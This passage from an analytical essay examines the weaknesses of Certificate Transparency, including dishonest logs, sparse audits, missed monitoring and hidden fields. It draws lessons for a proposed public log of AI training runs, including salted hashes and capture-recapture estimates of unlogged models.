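The visibility premise is that everyone sees the same log and that someone reads it. CT has had difficulty with both, although large companies run its logs and many people search them.

### Receipts are promises

A log receipt is a log operator's promise to publish a certificate, and the operator might break it. In *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (Educated Guesswork, 2023), the security engineer Eric Rescorla explains how a dishonest CA could exploit this to hide a false certificate for example.com. The CA would get receipts from operators who had agreed to leave the certificate out of their published logs. Browsers would accept the certificate because the receipts were valid, and the owner of example.com could read every entry in every log without finding it. Since Chrome requires receipts from at least two log operators,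 the CA would need two accomplices, or perhaps only one if it ran an accepted log itself.

An inclusion proof would expose the trick, but browsers can't require one for every certificate because they have to accept new certificates before the logs have added them. Rescorla points out that requiring proof only for older certificates wouldn't solve the problem, because a CA and its accomplices can always date a false certificate so that it looks new.

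Checking later creates a privacy problem. To get an inclusion proof, a browser has to tell the log which certificate it has seen, and so which site its user has visited. Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, reviewed the proposed ways round this and found serious limits in all of them:

- A browser could keep its own copy of the logs, but the hashes alone would have taken up 185.6 gigabytes in 2022.
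- Browsers could pass receipts back to the websites they visit, which would forward them to an auditor to check against the logs. At most 0.015% of domains had set this up when other researchers looked.
- A browser could send an auditor a zero-knowledge proof that some certificate is missing from a log. This takes a laptop more than five seconds, and the auditor can't follow it up without knowing which certificate is missing.

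CT's designers also expected browsers to compare tree heads with one another, which they called gossip. Rescorla knows of no browser that has done this. An early draft of CT's second version, edited by Laurie, said that Merkle trees "avoid the need to blindly trust logs". *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a later draft from the internet standards body IETF, says to treat each log as "a trusted third party", because a log could show different trees to different people.

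Rescorla still thinks CT is very useful. Most faulty certificates are mistakes that the CA isn't trying to hide, and a CA that does want to hide one has to find log operators willing to help.

A model hub would have less trouble, because it can make the uploader wait for an inclusion proof and pass the proof on to users. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a working service of this kind for encryption keys. The server sends each key with its inclusion proof, and the user's software checks the proof without sending anything to the log.

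### Chrome's audits

For years Chrome checked only that a recognised log had signed each receipt. Stark and Thompson (2020) acknowledged this in *Opt-in SCT Auditing* and proposed further checks. Google began checking a sample of receipts in March 2021. These audits allowed Google to stop requiring a receipt from one of its own logs, according to Ristić (2022) in *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*.

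Chrome's auditing depends on the user's setting for Safe Browsing, its protection against harmful sites. A Google engineer described the three settings in a reply in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* (Wang, 2022). With the default setting, Chrome picks a small share of connections and asks Google whether it knows the receipt, using a query that could refer to several different receipts. If Google should know the receipt but doesn't, Chrome uploads the certificate and the site's name. With enhanced protection, Chrome uploads them without sending a query first. Chrome does no auditing if the user has turned Safe Browsing off.

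Chrome picks about one connection in 10,000, according to another Google engineer's reply in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* (Lehmkuhl, 2024). If an attacker uses a hidden certificate on *n* separate connections, the chance that Chrome picks at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>n</sup>

The chance that Chrome picks at least one connection to audit is about 1% for 100 connections and 63% for 10,000. The DigiNotar attack affected 298,140 internet addresses. At one connection each, Chrome would have picked about 30, so the audits would almost certainly have caught the attack. This assumes that all the victims used Chrome with Safe Browsing on, and that the attacker, who already controlled their connections, did not block Chrome's messages to Google.

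The audits have found receipts for certificates that a log had failed to publish on time. But Joe DeBlasio of Google wrote in the same discussion that the sampling rate would have to be several orders of magnitude higher for the audits to be effective against a targeted attack. A higher rate would reduce users' privacy somewhat. Ryan Lehmkuhl, a doctoral student, calculated that because most visits are to popular sites, a query that could match many certificates often has only about two likely matches.

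Google also tests the logs directly. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes software that checks, in some cases almost immediately, whether each log is available, includes the certificates it should and has a consistent tree. These tests are good at finding accidents, which do happen. In 2023 DigiCert had to retire a log because one bit in one entry had flipped, and a Cloudflare log missed its deadline for thousands of certificates.

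If there were only a few hundred covered runs a year, an auditor of a training log could check the inclusion proof for every public model on a hub rather than only a sample. It would not see models that developers supplied privately, so customers would have to check those.

### Witnesses and new kinds of certificate

A log could show different trees to different people and still give each of them a valid inclusion proof. Witnesses make this harder. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last tree head it signed for a log. When the log sends a new head, the witness checks the consistency proof and signs the head only if the new tree extends the old one. The specification *tlog cosignature* lets users require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses before they trust an inclusion proof.

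Suppose a log has 15 witnesses and users require signatures from ten. Any two groups of ten must share at least five members, so users would accept two conflicting heads only if at least five witnesses broke their own rule and signed both.

This protection depends on the witnesses being independent of one another. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that volunteers around the world were looking after 15 purpose-built witness devices, but that Google's TrustFabric team operated the whole network. The article calls for more independent operators.

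Witnesses also don't judge what an entry contains, so they would sign a tree full of false training records as long as nobody had altered the earlier entries.

Google plans to build logging into the certificates themselves, using the design in IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2025). Each CA keeps a log of everything it issues and signs the tree heads. A certificate consists mainly of an inclusion proof and signatures on the tree head from the CA and others. The main purpose is to save space, because quantum-resistant signatures are large. But Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) adds that a CA will not be able to issue such a certificate without putting it in a public tree. Google was testing the design with Cloudflare at the time of the announcement and plans to issue the first public certificates in early 2027.

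Someone still has to make sure the tree stays public. According to *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like* (DeBlasio, 2026), Chrome will generally require a signature from one other organisation that keeps a copy of the CA's log. At first, CAs will have to keep these copies for one another, because companies have little incentive to run CT logs today. A dishonest CA could hide a certificate with the help of only one such organisation.

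A similar design would suit training records, with each large developer keeping its own log and competitors or universities keeping copies. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a later IETF draft, allows logs and their copies to drop entries for certificates that expired long ago. But model weights don't expire, so a training log would instead have to keep every entry for as long as anyone might use the model.

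### Monitors that miss certificates

Any domain owner can in principle read the logs, but most rely on monitoring services because the logs are far too large. Li, Lin and colleagues calculated in *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency* that in 2018 an owner covering only the necessary logs had to download about 28 gigabytes a day. The volume has grown since. Ayer's company, SSLMate, keeps the contents of every log in a 51-terabyte database.

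Li, Lin and colleagues tested the five services that offered a certificate search in October 2018. Nobody has a complete list of the certificates for a domain, so they combined the results from all five services and measured what share of the combined list each had missed. For the 1,000 most popular websites, the best service missed 12.6% of the certificates and the worst, run by Google, missed 52.3%. The true figures could be higher, because the combined list omits any certificate that all five missed.

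The services did better for less popular sites, and in one group the best of them missed only 0.1%. All five found the certificate for every popular domain that had only one. But a false certificate would give such a domain two, so this result doesn't show that the services would find it.

The researchers also obtained 102 certificates for domains of their own. Four services showed all of them within eight hours, but Facebook's was still missing 21 about four weeks after the first batch. These tests are old, and the services may have improved, but the logs have also changed in ways that can cause monitors to miss certificates. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, explains that Chrome at first required at least one receipt from a log of the older type, partly because monitors that had not yet adapted to the newer logs would otherwise have missed some certificates.

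### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Even a perfect monitor is useless if the domain owner ignores it. Cloudflare runs a public service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up the addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian CA, Fina, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them.

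A post on the discussion site Hacker News first drew attention to the certificates on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first one. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says that its staff then misjudged two reports from outsiders through its scheme for reporting security flaws. Cloudflare began investigating on 3 September, after Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025) described three of the certificates on a public mailing list. All three were still valid, and one was more than three months old.

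Cloudflare was unusually well placed to spot the Fina certificates. It operates CT logs and sells a monitoring service, and it knew it had not requested any certificates from Fina. It gives three reasons for missing them. Its monitor did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. The company had too many certificates for staff to review the alerts by hand, and it had not built good enough filters. It had also left alerts off for some of its domains because so many were irrelevant.

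Fina said the certificates were for internal tests and that it had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare could not verify this but found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates. The danger was limited because Chrome, Firefox, and the operating systems made by Apple and Google did not trust Fina by default, though Microsoft's did. Most software that uses the 1.1.1.1 service doesn't require log receipts, so the certificates would have worked in that software on Windows even if Fina had kept them out of the logs. For this reason, Cloudflare called the discovery lucky.

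Within a day of people starting to look, readers of the mailing list had pointed out more errors, including a Fina certificate for 2.2.2.2, an Oracle address, and others with internal network addresses or spaces in the domain names. All of these certificates had been public, some for a long time.

### Who would read training records

Cloudflare could be sure that the certificates were false as soon as it saw them, but no one who reads a training record can judge it that easily. If a developer claims to have trained a model from a random start on 5,000 chips, most outsiders have no way to tell whether it did.

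Some people would know part of the answer:

| Reader | What it could recognise as false | When it would not help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud company named in the record | A run it never hosted, or one with the wrong dates or number of chips | The developer owns its data centre |
| Developer of the stated parent model | A parent it never released or supplied | The record names no parent |
| Owner of a licensed data set | Use of data that it never supplied | The developer hides the data field |
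| Member of the developer's staff | Almost any false statement, or a missing run | Staff fear losing their jobs |

A log could automatically notify the companies named in a new entry, much as monitors alert domain owners. The cloud company would then mainly need to compare the entry with its billing records. But it might not want to accuse a large customer, so a rule might have to require it to confirm or dispute the entry.

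The developer's own staff would be the best readers of the log. They are also the only people in the table who could notice a missing run, because it would have no record identifying its cloud company or parent model. Unlike a confidential registry, a public log would at least let an engineer check whether a run they had worked on was listed, and would give them a specific omission to report if it was not.

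The volume of entries should not be a problem at first. The law firm projection cited earlier puts the number of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at just over 200 by 2030, and a small team could read every record for that many. Watching the millions of fine-tuned and quantised versions on Hugging Face would be much harder, and a log that included them would need filters like the ones Cloudflare lacked.

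Professional readers could look for records that contradict one another. For example, two records might list the same chips for the same week, or a developer's logged runs might use far fewer chip-hours than the data centre it has just built could supply. The second case would be a good reason to ask questions, though it would not prove that anything was missing, because running models for customers also uses chips. Regulators, universities and rival developers might all do this work if someone paid for it or they expected to gain from it.

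### Secrecy and name stripping

Developers would want to hide many of the fields readers would need. The same conflict arose in CT, where companies did not want to publish the names of internal servers. Drafts of CT's second version let a CA hide part of a name before logging it, so the log would show `?.example.com` instead of `merger-talks.example.com`. The published version left this option out. Symantec offered customers a similar option, and Chrome rejected the resulting receipts.

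Stripping subdomains from log entries also made the log less useful. If the owner of example.com saw an entry for `?.example.com`, it could not tell whether the certificate was one of its own or a false one for its login page. It would have to ask the CA, which might be the party under suspicion. Researchers who search the logs for names that imitate banks would also have found fewer of them.

In a training log, a stripped record might give the developer's name and the date but leave out the customer, the data and the chips. One such entry could fit several runs. If the developer also left out the hash of the weights, it could log one run and later present the same entry as the record of another.

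A salted hash hides a field without this weakness. The developer picks a long random number, the salt, and logs

c = SHA-256(salt ‖ field)

The developer keeps the salt and the field private. If a regulator later asks for the field, the developer hands over both, and the regulator recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the log. The developer cannot substitute a different value without changing the hash.

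Without a salt, outsiders could work out the contents of many hashed fields by guessing. Valsorda rejects plain hashes of email addresses for this reason, and training records would be no safer. Suppose a field gives the number of chips to the nearest hundred, up to 200,000, along with the start date and length of the run. With about 1,100 possible start dates and 365 possible lengths, there are roughly 800 million combinations, which a home computer could hash in minutes. A random 256-bit salt makes guessing impractical. With a separate salt for each field, the developer can reveal the number of chips without revealing the customer.

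| Field | If the developer strips it out | If the developer logs a salted hash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer or purpose | Nobody can check a later answer | A regulator can check a later answer |
| Chips, place and dates | Nobody can compare the logged run with the data centre's capacity | A regulator can, once it has the field and salt |
| Data | Copyright owners have only the developer's word | A court could order disclosure and check that the data list is the original one |
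| Starting model | The chain of parent records ends | The public cannot follow the chain, but a hub can if the developer shows it the field |

A salted hash proves only that the developer has not changed its answer since logging it, so a field that was false when it was logged will still match. The developer might also claim to have lost the salt needed to check the hash. Valsorda, whose service logs hashes of users' keys, warns that losing an original key would look the same as refusing to reveal a malicious one. A rule could treat a lost salt as a refusal, or require the developer to give the regulator an encrypted copy of each record when it makes the entry.

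Hiding fields also reduces the number of people who can check the log. If a record hides where the training took place, a cloud company cannot see that the record falsely names it. If every field is hidden, only the regulator can look for errors, and the log becomes little more than a confidential registry that nobody can secretly edit. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the developer's name, the date, a rough amount of computation and the name of any outside host, and to hide the rest for perhaps two years. The developer could then publish the salts. By then competitors would gain little from the details, but researchers could still check old records against one another.

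### Estimating how many certificates were missing

To estimate what is missing from a log, people need a second list of the same kind of items from another source, because even a careful reading of the log reveals only what is in it.

VanderSloot, Amann and colleagues (2016), in *Towards a Complete View of the Certificate Ecosystem*, compared eight sources of certificates in August and September 2016, when logging was still voluntary for most CAs. Besides the logs, they used several scans of the internet, the search engine Censys, which does its own scans for certificates, and the traffic of about 180,000 people at five North American institutions. Altogether they found 17.0 million valid certificates that Firefox's list of CAs supported, and the logs contained 90.5% of them.

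The logs lacked some kinds of certificates more than others. They had every certificate from Let's Encrypt, which logged everything it issued, but lacked 29.6% of those from the large seller GoDaddy. They lacked only 4.3% of certificates for names with "www", but 20.8% for names with "mail" and 50.8% for names with "vpn". Names with "vpn" usually belong to systems for connecting to a company's network from outside. Many certificates were in the logs only because Google's web crawler had found them, and other websites rarely link to a company's VPN.

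A standard method for estimating the total comes from the study of wild animals. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and release them, then later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of the whole population. For certificates, the log serves as the first batch and the Censys scan as the second:

| | Certificates |
| --- | --- |
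| In the logs | 15,374,936 |
| In Censys | 6,448,588 |
| In both | 4,927,174 |

The logs contained 4,927,174 of the 6,448,588 certificates that Censys had found, or 76.4%. If they contained the same share of all certificates, the total would be

15,374,936 × 6,448,588 / 4,927,174 ≈ 20.1 million

The two lists together contain 16.9 million different certificates, so about 3.2 million would be in neither. VanderSloot and colleagues did not make this estimate. In five of their other sources, they found only 92,886 certificates that were in neither list.

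The estimate of 20.1 million assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that being in one list doesn't change a certificate's chance of being in the other. The lists were not independent, for some reasons that make the estimate too high and others that make it too low.

Some certificates were easy to log but hard to find by scanning, which made the overlap between the lists smaller than chance would predict and the estimate too high. Let's Encrypt logged all of its roughly 4.8 million certificates, but Censys missed 90.8% of them. Many websites shared an internet address with others, and a scanner that did not request a site by name could receive the wrong certificate. Other certificates were probably not in use on any public site. Counting Let's Encrypt separately and applying the formula only to the remaining certificates gives 14.1 million for those, and a total of about 18.9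 million instead of 20.1 million.

Other certificates were hard to find by either method. For example, neither Google's crawler nor Censys would be able to reach a certificate from a CA that did not log if it was on a server inside a company's network. Such certificates make the estimate too low, but we cannot tell from the lists by how much, because another five million of them would have left all three numbers in the table unchanged.

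VanderSloot and colleagues used a better test for part of the web. They tried to connect to all 153 million domains ending in .com, .net and .org, both with and without "www". The logs and Censys together contained 98.5% of the certificates they received. This test does not require the logs and Censys to be independent, because the researchers worked from a complete list of domains. It covered only those endings and those two forms of each name, so it left out most mail and VPN servers.

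### Counting unlogged models

For models, the second list could come from a crawl of model hubs or from a public database that researchers compile from papers and company announcements. Suppose the log has records for 80 public models above the threshold, a database lists 60, and 48 are in both. The estimated total is 80 × 60 / 48 = 100, so 20 models are missing from the log. The database includes 12 of these, and the other eight are in neither list.

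The 12 named models would probably be more useful than the estimate, because a regulator could ask the developers why those models were missing from the log. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. Even if the lists were independent, chance alone would give a range of about 92 to 108 models in total.

Matching the lists would also be harder than it is for certificates. A hub may have a quantised copy whose hash differs from the one in the log, and a database may list a product name that covers several models. If researchers missed six of the 48 matches, the estimate would rise from 100 to 114, and they would look for models that don't exist. The people compiling the database might also have to guess how much computation a model took, so some entries might fall below the threshold.

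The lists would not be independent either. A large developer with lawyers and a publicity department is more likely both to log its models and to get them into a database, while an obscure developer may do neither. As with certificates on private networks, this would make the estimate too low.

A hub crawl has a further problem if the hub enforces the logging rule. Every large model on the hub will be in the log, because the hub has refused the others. The crawl will find nothing missing, whatever developers do elsewhere. In the earlier example of 20 covered runs, a crawl would find the eight public models, all of them logged, and the formula would give

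8 × 8 / 8 = 8

The other 12 runs could not have appeared in either list, so they do not affect the calculation. A longer crawl or a better database of public models would produce the same estimate.

The method works better for models that developers publish outside the rule's reach. If three of the eight public models were available only on ModelScope or as torrents, the log would contain the other five. A crawl that included ModelScope and torrents would find all eight, five of them logged, and the estimate would be 5 × 8 / 5 = 8. Researchers would then know which three models were missing from the log.

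The second list can count internal models only if its source does not depend on publication. Leaks and interviews with staff could supply some names, but people are more likely to talk about some runs than others. Random samples of computing work would be more reliable. An inspector could pick 200 chip-hours at random from a data centre's records and ask which job used each one. If 30 of them belonged to covered runs that were not in the log, then unlogged runs probably took up between 10% and 20% of the centre's computing time. Because the inspector chooses the sample, this method works whether or not the developer planned to release the model, as long as the records are accurate. But inspectors can sample only the data centres they know about and can enter.
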